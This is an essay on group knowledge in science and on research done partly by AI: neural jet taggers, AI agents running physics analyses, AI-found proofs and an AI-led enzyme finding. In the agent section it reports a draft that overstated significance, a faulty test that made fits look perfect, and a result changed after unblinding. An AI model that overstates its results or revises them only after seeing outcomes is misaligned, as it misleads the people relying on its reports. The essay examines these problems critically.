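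Giere (2002), in *Distributed Cognition in Epistemic Cultures*, replied that both fields involve distributed cognition, in which a thinking task is divided among several people and instruments. He modeled his account on the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins's study of navigation on a US Navy ship, where the crew and their instruments work out the ship's position together. The example is clearer evidence that a group can produce knowledge than that it can know something its members don't. Some philosophers say that the crew as a whole knows where the ship is although no sailor does, but anyone who reads the position off the chart knows it too.

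In *Computation and Agency in Scientific Cognition* (2003), Giere's own example was the Hubble Space Telescope. He divided the Hubble system into the telescope itself (best described as a physical system), the computers, and the astronomers who interpret the images. All three contribute to the thinking, but Giere saw no need to credit the whole system with knowledge, a mind or consciousness, and he counted only the people in it as agents. OPERA's cable fault supports him on this point, because it was the physicists who were mistaken and had to find the fault.

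According to *The Problem of Agency in Scientific Distributed Cognitive Systems* (2004), whether such systems require wider notions of knowledge and mind is a question about which theory best suits the study of science, not a straightforward factual one. Vaesen objected that Giere still modeled distributed cognition on the thinking of an individual. In *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound* (2011), Giere kept people at the center of distributed cognition.

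Another criticism, made in *The subject of knowledge in collaborative science*, is that either side's approach may leave some scientific knowledge without any identifiable individual who knows it. A defender of group knowledge might happily accept this, but it would be awkward for an outsider who wanted to ask someone about the result.

### Joint commitment

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert analyzes group belief as a joint commitment to believe something as a body. She rejects the simple summative view, which holds that a group believes something if all its members do. Her counterexample is a group whose members all believe the same thing but keep quiet for fear of ridicule, so none of them has any reason to think that the others agree. It seems wrong to say that the group believes it. *Science as collective knowledge* (2013) notes that Gilbert extended the idea to science in 2000, arguing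 that scientific knowledge includes the collective beliefs of scientific communities.

Joint commitment describes well how a collaboration comes to hold a position, as CMS does when its members let a paper go out under their names. A member who privately doubts the result can still accept that it is now CMS's view. The account also explains why the collaboration, and not just the analysis team, has to correct the paper if it is wrong.

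But joint commitment explains at most how a group believes something. A collaboration can commit itself to a false result as firmly as to a true one, and its commitment isn't evidence for the result. To count as knowledge, the belief must also be true and well supported, which again raises the question of who must have the support. The account is also harder to apply to a whole field, whose members may never have agreed on anything together.

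### Dr. Q. and Dr. N.

The philosopher Alexander Bird avoids joint commitments by comparing what knowledge does in a community with what it does in a person. A person takes in information, has some means of sorting true from false, and uses the results to act and to think further. Bird argues that a scientific community does the same with its journals. Povich, in *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*, quotes the three features that Bird requires of such a community:

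- It characteristically produces statements that can be true or false, such as the claims in journal articles.
- It has mechanisms, such as peer review, whose function is to make those statements more likely to be true.
- The statements feed into its actions or its further research.

The community then knows a particular claim if the claim is true and the members who need it have access to it. Jennifer Lackey, Bird's main critic, assembled this condition from his work, and Povich accepts it, but Bird did not propose it as a strict definition.

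Bird illustrates the account with two imaginary scientists. Dr. Q. is a recluse who makes a discovery and dies with the results hidden among her papers. She knew the result, but the scientific community never did. Dr. N. publishes her result in a reputable journal, and after her death everyone forgets it. Bird says the community still knows it, because anyone can look it up. If Bird is right, two communities whose members have the same thoughts could still differ in what they know, because only one has Dr. N.'s article on its shelves.

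Hiller and Randall (2022), in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, defend a similar view with an example that doesn't depend on forgetting. A thousand people want to know the first million digits of pi. Each memorizes a different block of 1,000 digits, and a sheet of paper lists their names in the order of their blocks. Hiller and Randall say the society knows all million digits, though no member does or could. If someone destroys the sheet, the society loses this knowledge at once, even if nobody has noticed.

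Another of Hiller and Randall's examples, adapted from Lackey, shows that access isn't enough. One Chicago police officer knows that a boy is missing, a second knows what he was wearing, and a third has seen a boy in those clothes walking with a man. Nobody puts the three facts together. Hiller and Randall agree with Lackey that the department doesn't know where the boy probably is, even though an officer could have worked it out by asking the other two. They add a computer that collects all reports and prints out matches. They say the department now knows as soon as the printout appears, before anyone has read it, but doesn't know if the computer has broken down without anyone noticing. The officers' thoughts are the same in both cases.

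On this version, a group knows something only if its working arrangements are designed to handle that kind of information and are functioning. Bird had made a similar qualification. He wrote that the information must be able to play a role in the group's decisions, and that access is usually how this happens.

The standard isn't trivial to meet. Bird's main example of a community that meets it is semiconductor physicists. *Are philosophers functionally integrated enough to socially know* (2025) concludes that some specialist communities in philosophy ought to meet it but don't seem to yet.

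### Acting on a forgotten result

Lackey argues that the community doesn't know Dr. N.'s result because it couldn't reasonably act on it. If a group knows something, it is reasonable for the group to act as if it were true. But a group acts only when at least one member does something that contributes to the action. Suppose regulators approve a drug that is safe only if Dr. N. was right. None of them has heard of the result, so they have no good reason for the approval, and it is luck if the drug is safe.

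Povich replies that the community in this story acts in accordance with the result but not on it. A driver who knows a bridge is closed might take another road only because it is prettier. The choice fits what the driver knows but doesn't come from it, and nobody would conclude that the driver didn't know about the bridge. Similarly, the community acts on Dr. N.'s result only if her article plays a part in the decision.

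Povich describes how that could happen without anyone being aware of the result. A reliable program checks old publications for features such as statistical significance and effect size. It finds Dr. N.'s article and passes the result to a second program, which the community trusts for good reason. The second program recommends developing a drug, and someone clicks "approve."

The person who clicks acts reasonably, but the explanation doesn't require the community to know Dr. N.'s result. The person knows that the program is reliable and that it recommends the drug. The click would have been just as reasonable if the program had picked out one of its rare false results. Povich could answer that people also act reasonably on false memories and still know what they remember correctly. So the case shows that a forgotten result can guide a group's actions, but a summativist can still describe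 it as people relying on a machine.

Lackey had already discussed a case of this kind. The 47 members of a UN population commission enter their data separately, and a computer calculates that the Latino birth rate in the United States is rising and sends this conclusion to a newspaper before any member has seen it. Lackey doubts that the commission acts when the computer sends the conclusion, any more than an automatic door acts when it opens. If the members had to vote on money for programs involving Latinos, they would vote without using the conclusion.

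Hiller and Randall reply that the commission could decide in advance to vote yes if the data showed a rise. An assistant who knew nothing about the data could then cast the vote. LHC triggers similarly apply physicists' rules to events that nobody has seen. It seems more natural to say that ATLAS's members know what the trigger does than to say that ATLAS itself knows something about each discarded event.

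### Evidence against the forgotten result

Lackey's second objection relies on the fact that people can lose knowledge when they acquire strong evidence against it. Suppose that most scientists come to believe that Dr. N.'s result is false, without remembering her article. They say so at conferences and approve drugs on that basis. The community now seems to believe the opposite of what Bird says it knows. If this belief destroys the knowledge, social knowledge may be rare, because scientists hold many conflicting opinions. It would also be odd if members' beliefs could destroy the community's knowledge but weren't needed to create it. If the belief doesn't destroy the knowledge, the community can know something while believing the opposite, and it is hard to call such a group rational.

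Povich argues that the article may instead undermine the widespread belief. Searching the literature is a reliable method, and if the community had done so, it would have reached a different view. The community resembles a person who could have remembered contrary evidence but didn't try. If other articles misleadingly support the opposite view, the two sides may cancel out, and the community knows neither. Povich also offers an account without cancellation, in which the community knows Dr. N.'s result and its mistake is to believe something else that it doesn't know.

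The first reply depends on how good the search is. Someone who had never heard of Dr. N.'s result would have to look for it in the right place, and a search that found ten articles for the popular view and one against it might not persuade many people. Povich finds it plausible that the search would be reliable enough, but that depends on the field and its indexes.

Lackey would say that the community is merely in a position to know the result, like someone with an unopened letter in which a friend confesses to a crime. Povich compares the article to a memory someone hasn't recalled lately. Dr. N.'s article is somewhat more like a memory, because people once read it. An article that nobody ever absorbed is more like the letter, but Bird's conditions treat both articles alike as long as they are accessible. In practice, how likely someone is to find the article when they need it matters more,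 and both sides could agree on that while disagreeing about the word "know."

### "The community understands"

Khalifa and Goldberg, in *Do Scientific Communities Understand?* (2025), think that philosophers can describe scientific understanding without supposing that communities understand anything. They propose treating "the community understands hunger's effect on aggression" as a loose but convenient way of saying that at least one member understands this, partly thanks to the community, and has communicated it according to the community's norms, usually in a journal.

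Khalifa and Goldberg's example is a review article on aggression in animals. A single paragraph about hunger draws on 12 publications with 67 coauthors. In one of these studies, researchers compared three hormonal explanations for why hungry male zebra finches are more aggressive. Fasting birds had less testosterone than fed ones, which counted against one explanation. The researchers took their method of sampling brain tissue from colleagues and their hormone tests from manufacturers. They depended on other people at every stage, but Khalifa and Goldberg see no need here for a knower beyond the individual scientists.

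One odd consequence of the proposal is that someone could say astronomers as a community understood planetary orbits in 1543, when Copernicus published his theory that the planets circle the Sun, although most of his colleagues didn't accept it. Khalifa and Goldberg defend this and point out that a speaker can add that few astronomers appreciated it at the time. They are recommending a way to use such sentences rather than describing current usage.

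Khalifa and Goldberg apply the same approach to automated results. Bird had suggested that a computer could collect, analyze and publish data, and so add to scientific knowledge without human involvement. Khalifa and Goldberg compare this to a laboratory thermometer that posts its readings on a website. If nobody on the team looks at the thermometer or the site, the team doesn't know the temperature but is in a position to find out. They add that some person should answer for an instrument's failure, which is a reason to classify the automated system as an instrument and not as part of a collective knower. The same reasoning would apply to Povich's two programs.

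On Khalifa and Goldberg's proposal, nobody should say, even loosely, that a community understands something if none of its members does. They make this claim only for whole fields, such as neuroscience. They leave open whether it applies to smaller groups, such as laboratories and coauthors, so they take no position on ATLAS. Their claim is also about understanding a phenomenon, which differs from understanding the evidence for a result. If the proposal covered collaborations, we could say that ATLAS understands the Higgs boson, because many members understand what it does. We could not say that ATLAS understands every step of its mass measurement, because no member does. "Part-by-part understanding" is a more accurate description, and an outsider can also use it to see what to check.

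### The classification of finite simple groups

Nielsen's second example of a result beyond individual understanding is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in pure mathematics. It is a good test of these views because it involves hardly any instruments. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the eight ways of turning or flipping a square so that it looks the same. All finite groups are built from simple ones, much as whole numbers are products of primes. According to the theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of three large families or is one of 26 exceptions. The largest exception, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

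According to the University of Warwick's *Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, the proof of this classification takes up about 20,000 journal pages in over 500 articles, and more than 100 mathematicians contributed to it. *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* (Habgood-Coote and Tanswell, 2023) draws on a history by Alma Steingart to ask who knows the proof. Nobody has read all of it. One mathematician who reviewed a 260-page article for a journal of reviews wrote that he had "neither read nor followed all of the details." Daniel Gorenstein, who came closest to managing the project, admitted that neither he nor the referee could follow another contributor's argument.

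Gorenstein announced that the proof was complete as of February 1981. But it relied on a faulty sketch for one class of groups, called quasithin. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with a work of about 1,000 pages. So for 23 years mathematicians had no complete proof of a theorem that most specialists believed and that they now regard as true.

Habgood-Coote and Tanswell distinguish three senses of knowing such a theorem: knowing that it is true, knowing the proof well enough to carry it out, and believing the theorem because one has carried out the proof. An individual can know that it is true by relying on the specialists. Only the specialists as a community could know it in the other two senses, because each knows some parts of the proof and a few know how the parts fit together. NASA knows how to build a space shuttle in the same way. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell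 don't think this makes the community an agent with its own intentions.

The table applies the different views to three periods. The first three rows extend positions that philosophers developed for other cases.

| View | 1981, with the gap | From 2004 | After the last experts die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summative | Nobody knew the theorem from a proof, so the group didn't either | The group knows the theorem if enough members can rely on each other | Still known if later mathematicians can rely on the record |
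| Gilbert | The group may have believed the theorem, but didn't know it from a proof | The belief now has a proof behind it | The belief lasts while mathematicians stand by it |
| Bird | The group seems to have known the theorem | Known | Known while the articles are accessible |
| Habgood-Coote and Tanswell, on knowing the proof | The group didn't know the proof | Members know it between them, if every part has someone who understands it | Lost, unless others learn it first |

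The theorem's status in 1981 is a problem for Bird's account. It met his conditions, since it was true, mathematicians had published it, their field had referees, and others used it in their own work. But it is hard to accept that the community knew the theorem when a large part of the proof was missing. Bird could reply that referees check proofs and not announcements, so the theorem hadn't been through the filter. Hiller and Randall's requirement that the filter work would also help exclude this case. Either way, the community's procedures must have worked for the particular result, not just be good in general.

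The condition in the last row for 2004 may not have held. Some contributors, including Gorenstein, were dead by then, so there may already have been parts of the proof that no living person understood. If so, the living members of the community never understood the whole proof between them, because some contributors died before others had finished.

The proof also contains many small errors. Specialists call an error "local" if experts could correct it with known methods without changing the result. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell call a proof fixable if all its errors are local, and point out that only a community could fix this one. A skeptic can reply that nobody has defined the exact boundary between local and serious errors.

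Specialists mostly argued against a missing group by saying that so many people had worked on the problem from so many directions that someone would have noticed it. This is good reasoning if people are looking, would recognize a mistake and would make it public. But mathematicians often report errors privately to the author, and specialists were already this confident in 1980, when the quasithin part of the proof was missing. John Thompson, one of the leading contributors, answered "absolutely not. No chance" when asked whether he could find a missing group if St. Peter refused to let him into heaven without it.

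Mathematicians have traditionally expected that one competent person could survey a proof and be convinced by it. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell say that anyone who keeps this standard must deny that the classification of finite simple groups is proved. The alternatives are to drop the standard or to apply it to a community, whose members can together survey all the parts and the connections between them. The two authors favor the second alternative, but think the mathematician Kevin Buzzard is justified in raising doubts, since the available proof still seems to rely on papers that cite others that never appeared. Applying the standard to a community is reasonable for a proof this long, provided somebody checks that its members cover every part.

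A small team is now writing a shorter, unified proof. They expect it to fill about eleven volumes and 3,000 to 4,000 pages, and eight had appeared by 2018. Smith explained the urgency in 2015: "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget." The new proof will correct errors and record results that specialists knew but never wrote down. Later mathematicians will still have to learn it for anyone to understand it, and the same is true of computer-checked proofs found with AI.

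## AI in research: which parts people still understand

Particle physicists have relied for years on neural networks that nobody can follow step by step. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a huge number of values that a computer adjusts during training, rather than on rules someone wrote. Physicists can look up every value, but they can't tell from the values why the network gave a particular answer. More recently, AI agents have run whole physics analyses, and AI models have found proofs of famous conjectures. People understand some parts of this work much better than others.

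### Calibrating a network nobody can read

ATLAS uses a network called GN2 to identify jets that come from bottom quarks. It was trained on simulated jets, and the simulation doesn't match the detector exactly. *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* (2025) explains that correcting every badly simulated input separately isn't practical. Physicists instead measure how often the finished network succeeds at five settings, which are meant to catch between 65% and 90% of bottom-quark jets.

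Suppose the network tags 80% of bottom-quark jets in simulation but only 77% in real data. Physicists correct for this as they do for electrons, by counting each tagged jet in the simulation as 0.77/0.80, or about 0.96 of a jet. They count each untagged one as 0.23/0.20 = 1.15, which keeps the total number of jets the same. If an analysis needs two tagged jets, the correction is 0.96², or about 0.93, and a team that forgot it would predict about 8% too many events.

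To measure the 77%, physicists need real jets that they know come from bottom quarks. A top quark nearly always decays into a bottom quark and a W boson, so events with two top quarks usually contain two such jets. If they all contained exactly two, physicists could get the efficiency by counting the events with both jets tagged (N₂) and with only one tagged (N₁):

efficiency = 2N₂ ÷ (2N₂ + N₁)

For example, 593 events with two tags and 354 with one give an efficiency of 1,186/1,540, or 77%. In practice, some of the jets come from other quarks or gluons, so a fit estimates the efficiency and the mixture of jets together. *Measurement of the b-jet identification efficiency in dileptonic tt̄ events* (2026) did this for GN2 with data from 2022 and 2023. The correction factors ranged from 0.9 to 1.3, depending on the jet's momentum and the network's score. *A continuous calibration of the ATLAS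 flavour-tagging classifiers via optimal transportation maps* (2025) describes another ATLAS method, which corrects the whole range of scores instead of a few fixed settings.

Physicists know how the GN2 network behaves but not how it reaches its answers. That knowledge is enough as long as the jets in an analysis resemble those used to calibrate it. CMS physicists expected their electron calibration to be slightly wrong for photons because they knew how showers develop in a damaged crystal. Nobody understands GN2 well enough to predict its errors this way, so physicists have to find its weak points by testing.

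Better networks may need more of this testing. *Proceedings of "Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation"* (2026) reports that GN3 lets through less than half as many jets from light quarks and gluons as its predecessor, GN2. But *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026) finds that as ATLAS's networks have improved, the gap between their performance in simulation and in real data has grown. A likely reason is that better networks use finer details of a jet, which are harder to simulate correctly.

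### Agents that run a whole analysis

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out tasks with many steps, such as writing and running analysis code. *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents* (Gendreau-Distler and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that wrote and corrected the code for a measurement of Higgs decays into two photons, using public ATLAS data. People had fixed the sequence of steps in advance. In 2026, Anthony Badea and colleagues used an agent for a measurement from public LEP data, and a physicist gave it detailed feedback after each attempt.

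*AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* gives agents much more freedom. Eric Moreno and colleagues wrote general instructions on how collaborations work, then started each analysis with a prompt of a few lines. Agents running on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, chose the method, wrote the code, estimated the uncertainties and drafted the report. Other agents reviewed each stage. One reviewer saw only the prompt and the work, so that the project's checklists wouldn't influence how it judged the physics. The agents first analyzed a tenth of the data in the signal region, then waited for a person to approve the full unblinding. An analysis took about ten hours on a subscription that costs $200 a month.

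Moreno and colleagues report five analyses of ALEPH data and one of CMS data. They compared nine of the results with published values, and eight agreed to within two sigma. The ninth, the width of the Z boson, was 3.4 sigma too low. Chance produces a gap that large about once in 1,500 measurements, so this is almost certainly a mistake. In their own report, the AI agents attribute it to an event selection that kept different shares of events at different beam energies, which the correction didn't fully account for.

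The eight agreements are weaker evidence than they look. The ALEPH results use much of the same data as the published ones, so they should agree more closely than independent measurements would. In the CMS analysis, the agents measured how often Higgs bosons decay into tau leptons, relative to the Standard Model's prediction. They found 1.20 ± 1.13, and CMS had published 1.01 ± 0.41. These agree very well, but the agents' result is also only 1.1 sigma from zero, the value that would mean no such decays occur.

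The CMS result also changed after unblinding. The first result was 0.34 ± 1.20. The agents then noticed that they had assumed an arbitrary uncertainty for the main background, even though they had already measured it directly. Using the measurement changed the result to 1.20, close to the expected value of 1. This improved the analysis, but it is also how stopping bias works, because nobody might have looked for a mistake if the first result had been 1.0. In the same analysis, a faulty test had made every fit look nearly perfect until the agents replaced it.

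All the agents in these analyses, including the reviewers, ran on the same model, so they could easily overlook the same things. The team repeated the CMS analysis once with each of two other models. The results differed but were compatible, and one was negative. With one run per model, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the models rather than chance variation between runs.

One analysis mapped the angles and momenta at which the quarks from Z decays radiate, which nobody had measured before in electron-positron collisions. There is no earlier value to compare it with, so Moreno and colleagues present it as a candidate for others to check. A reviewing agent caught one serious problem in a draft, which had oversimplified how the systematic errors were correlated and so claimed to rule out the standard simulations "at high significance".

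The agents' code and reports are written for people to read, unlike the values inside GN2, so a specialist could understand any of these analyses. The team has closely examined only two of the six so far. It also found that the agents often identified a weakness correctly but didn't fix it. In Collider-Bench, a benchmark from May 2026, agents had to reproduce published LHC searches in simulation, and none reliably beat an agent working with a physicist.

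*Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026) tested whether an agent could reconstruct a published study for CEPC, a collider planned in China. Published results are harder to hide, and the agent was told not to tune its work to them. That instruction is a weaker safeguard than the one in the Muon g-2 experiment, where the analysts couldn't use the clock frequency because it was kept secret from them.

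### Faster formulas and a longer calculation

AI agents can also improve the calculations that physicists compare with their data. In *AI agents act as search tool for more efficient collider physics calculations*, Wehlen (2026) reports that language models have proposed better algorithms for scattering amplitudes, which determine how likely a collision is to produce given particles. Simulations have to compute these amplitudes repeatedly.

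In *Scattering Amplitudes as Programs*, Gu and Krippendorf (2026) had AI agents rewrite a program that calculates scattering amplitudes for 20 processes. After each change, a fixed test compared the program with a trusted reference on fresh examples and rejected it if any answer was off by more than one part in a million. Programs that passed were ranked by how few arithmetic operations they needed. After 42 rounds, the total number of operations had fallen by a factor of 47.7, from 195 million to 4.1 million, and the running time had fallen by a factor of 5.9. For gluon collisions, the new program is still at least 13 times slower than MadGraph, a standard tool that uses a faster programming language.

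People can understand what the agents did. Gu and Krippendorf list the idea behind each stage of the improvement, and most of these ideas are familiar to specialists. The first, for example, was to reuse intermediate results that the program had been recalculating for each ordering of the particles, which removed 70% of the arithmetic. Readers can't tell from the list exactly how much each idea contributed, because the agents often changed several things at once.

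In August 2026, Claude extended a famous calculation in a simplified theory of particles from eight levels of correction to nine. *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* (Zhang, 2026) reports that two Anthropic physicists started the calculation with a single prompt and that it ran for days almost unsupervised. Matt von Hippel, a physicist turned science writer, had set the problem as a public challenge earlier that month, and wrote about the result in *It Got to My Field* (4gravitons, 2026) when Anthropic announced it in September. Claude did the calculation in two ways and got the same value for each of more than 100,000 coefficients. Lance Dixon, who had helped develop the method and led the eight-level calculation, verified the result independently. Specialists know the rules that determine the coefficients, so nobody has to understand each one individually.

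### A certified proof and an understood one

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where an expression called the zeta function equals zero. It implies that the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by at most roughly √x. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean.

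Lean is a language for formal proofs, in which a computer checks every step. In an ordinary proof, small chances of error add up over thousands of steps. In Lean, a small program called a kernel applies the same rules to every line, so length adds hardly any risk. Readers still have to trust the kernel and check that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Two independent kernels accepted the proof within a day, and its conclusions matched the standard statements in Lean's shared library, according to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the organizations behind Lean and its library declared "full confidence" in the proof. Nobody had to know or trust Alpöge, which removes that part of the problem Hardwig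 described.

Understanding the proof has taken longer. Alpöge guided the approach, but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," and released no paper explaining the argument. According to Landymore, a written version would be about 60,000 pages, far longer than the classification of finite simple groups. At least one author understood each part of that classification when it was written. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying of the Riemann hypothesis, a few days after the release, that "we don't even know why the theorem is true."

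Mathematicians could soon describe the outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* divides the proof into 14 components and three main steps:

1. Certain sums over prime numbers stay below about √x throughout long stretches of numbers, however far out one looks.
2. A zero in the wrong place would make such a sum grow faster. If the zero were at 0.6 instead of 0.5, for example, the sum would reach about x^0.6. When x is 10²⁰, this is 10¹² instead of 10¹⁰. So there are no zeros to the right of the line where they should be.
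3. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs, so there are none to the left either.

Specialists understand the last two steps well. The difficulty lies in the first, which uses extremely long chains of a technique called theta lifts.

On November 25 a version of 76,000 lines appeared, less than 1/200 of the original length. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed both versions with computer checks and wrote an exposition. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) draws on that exposition and on a simplification by another mathematician, Sernau, to give a short, readable derivation. It explicitly leaves out the derivation of one of the arithmetic bounds the argument needs. Twelve days after the release, mathematicians had made fast progress, but this readable version still had a gap in the arithmetic, the hardest part of the proof.

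The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, also from November 2026, shows that people can come to understand an AI proof much sooner. The conjecture concerns polynomials whose variables are bits, each 0 or 1, and whose value is between 0 and 1. It is that if such a polynomial has low degree and its value varies substantially, at least one bit must have a noticeable influence on it (Aaronson, 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*). The average of 100 bits, for example, has no influential bit, since flipping one changes the average by only 0.01. This is consistent with the conjecture because the average typically varies by only 0.05.

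The theorem matters for quantum computers because the probability that a quantum algorithm answers "yes" is a polynomial in the bits it reads, with a degree at most twice the number of reads. An ordinary computer can therefore keep looking up the most influential remaining bit until the answer hardly depends on the rest. The theorem guarantees that this doesn't take too many steps on most inputs. So quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads than ordinary computers.

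On November 6, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced the proof in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), with a complete version in Lean. PSI's research system used an unreleased Anthropic model. A day later, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) published a guide to the proof, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*. The four computer scientists had received the proof beforehand and "worked to understand it." Their guide organizes it into four steps and connects each to earlier mathematics. They used Anthropic's public models, but they can now explain the argument themselves.

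Lean certified both proofs, so mathematicians have equally good reason to believe both theorems. But someone who understands a proof can also judge whether its method would solve other problems and which of its assumptions matter. According to McBurnett, Terence Tao has argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for explaining proofs. Research teams can also choose when to study a result. When Claude found a lesser result about the zeta function earlier in 2026, Anthropic had two of its mathematicians study it while another employee worked with Claude on the Lean version.

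### An enzyme system with no known function

CRISPR is a defense system in which bacteria use enzymes to cut up the DNA of viruses, and biologists have turned it into a tool for editing genes. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. The evidence is an unusual pattern in the DNA of viruses. Biologists can look for the same pattern in the databases, but as of early October nobody knew what the system does.

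People also disagree about where the idea came from. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, as calling it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. The Irish Times (2026), in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, reports Anthropic's reply that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't read them. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

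Whether the agents found the pattern without any hint affects the strength of the evidence as well as who gets credit. If they did, two groups have noticed it independently, which makes it less likely to be a mistake. If the idea reached them from Copenhagen, there is only one discovery. Outsiders would need a complete record of the search, including what people told the agents, to know which happened.

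### Understood, tested, certified or none of these

| Case | Does anyone understand it? | Tested by its behavior? | Certified by a checker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks that identify jets | Not how they reach their answers | Yes, on real jets | No |
| Agents' repeats of known measurements | Anyone with the expertise can, but people have closely examined only one | Yes; eight of nine values agreed | No |
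| Agents' new measurement of Z decays | People have examined it, but not confirmed it | Only by the agents' own checks | No |
| Faster amplitude programs | Yes | Yes, against trusted programs | No |
| Nine-level calculation | Yes, the method | Yes, in two ways and by Dixon | No |
| Riemann hypothesis | The outline, but a readable account still has a gap | Not needed for a proof | Yes |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Yes | Not needed for a proof | Yes |
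| Enzyme system | The DNA pattern, but not its function | No known function to test | No |

The enzyme system's function belongs under "none of these", and the new measurement of Z decays nearly does too. No one understands the jet networks or the Riemann proof part by part. Mathematicians may eventually understand the proof that way, since they are already simplifying it. Physicists have no similar prospect with GN2, and they have to measure its efficiency again for each new version.

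Only mathematical results can be certified. The proof checker Lean can check that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but it couldn't have found the loose cable in the OPERA neutrino experiment, and it can't establish what an enzyme does. Biologists would have to make the enzyme and test it.

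## Who answers for a part made by AI

Supporters of AI in research can argue that a result with parts made by AI needs no new standard, because science already relies on results that no single person fully understands. Physicists accept the measured mass of the Higgs boson although none of them could check every step, and they are right to, because each has good reasons to rely on the others. Someone who can't judge the photon calibration has to take it on trust, whether a colleague or a neural network produced it.

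This is true of most readers. A theorist who looks up the Higgs mass sees a number and an error bar either way. But one good reason to rely on the calibration is that people in CMS understand and can defend it. The precedent mostly supports relying on parts that the reader doesn't understand, and is much weaker support for relying on parts that nobody understands.

### Parts that no person understands

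Koskinen (2023) bases an objection on this difference in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*. Most philosophers in social epistemology, the study of how people gain knowledge through one another, think that scientists have to trust their colleagues, not merely rely on them. A colleague who cheats betrays that trust, but a rope that breaks doesn't betray the climber who relied on it. Scientists can still use instruments they don't understand, as long as somebody trustworthy understands and answers for them. In the same way, a driver crossing a bridge trusts the engineers who built it.

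Koskinen argues that machine learning breaks this arrangement. A physicist who doesn't understand the laser system in CMS can learn about it or ask a specialist. With many neural networks there is nobody to ask, because even the developers can't follow how the network reaches its results. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called such processes essentially opaque, meaning that humans cannot know everything relevant about them. Koskinen's example is a small, colorful patch that the computer scientist Tom Brown and colleagues designed in 2017. When the patch appeared in a photograph, image classifiers labeled almost any scene as a toaster. A scientist would notice a seagull labeled as a toaster, but could easily miss a subtler mistake.

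One possible solution is to treat the scientist and the program as a single extended agent, with the scientist answering for both. On one version of this idea, the scientist must be able to notice when the program goes wrong, which is difficult if the program is opaque. On another, people don't need to monitor a tool that has become part of their thinking, but they have to accept its output more or less automatically. Computer scientists instead keep testing neural networks for weaknesses. Koskinen concludes that no existing account fits both the need for trust and the way scientists now work. This criticism of the philosophical accounts doesn't imply that results obtained with AI are usually wrong.

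Peters (2024) replies in *Living with Uncertainty* that scientists always risk being wrong when they generalize from evidence, so demanding full transparency may hold AI to a higher standard than people. Koskinen had already considered the similar point that human minds are opaque too. But scientists don't accept a colleague's hunch as a justification. They ask for reasons that others can examine, regardless of what went on in the colleague's head. If a network's output is itself the evidence, there may be no separate reasons to examine.

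That is a good answer about a single output, such as GN2's score for one jet. It is weaker for the network as a whole, because physicists have measured how often GN2 succeeds on real jets, and anyone with the expertise can examine the measurement. *Of Opaque Oracles* argues that people can rely on an opaque system in this way without trusting it, and gives the example of AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists can compare its predictions with shapes measured in the laboratory. They still have to trust whoever did the measuring, but those people understand their own tests. So a person can answer for the use of a network without understanding it, though only for cases like those tested.

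Koskinen also accepts that opacity is harmless when AI only suggests an idea and people justify it separately. This exception is broad enough to cover the Riemann proof. Nobody can follow how Claude came up with each step, but Lean checks the steps regardless of where they came from.

Another reply is that the precedent was never complete. JADE's physicists depended on a program whose source code had gone missing, and everyone who understood certain parts of the classification of finite simple groups may have died. Even in a working collaboration, people may struggle to find out what is known. *chATLAS* (2025), a talk on ATLAS's official AI assistant, describes decades of documentation spread across wikis, meeting agendas, tutorials and other systems. But people treated the worst of these gaps as problems to repair. A newcomer can also work out what a departed colleague's code does by reading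 it, whereas reading the values inside GN2 doesn't help in the same way.

### No career to lose

A physicist who fakes a calibration risks their career, which gives colleagues some reason to believe the calibration even if they don't know the physicist. An AI model faces no such risk. But that risk mainly deters fraud and carelessness, and most errors in a long analysis are honest mistakes that no punishment would prevent. A collaboration can also stop using a model that performs badly, and the person who used it still has a reputation to protect.

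This works only if someone catches the people who use AI. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) describes selecting papers for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms. One team admitted that they had never read their own submission. A language model had generated the whole paper, and they wanted to see whether it would get past the referees. The conference required authors to disclose their use of AI, but those who broke the rule rarely faced discipline.

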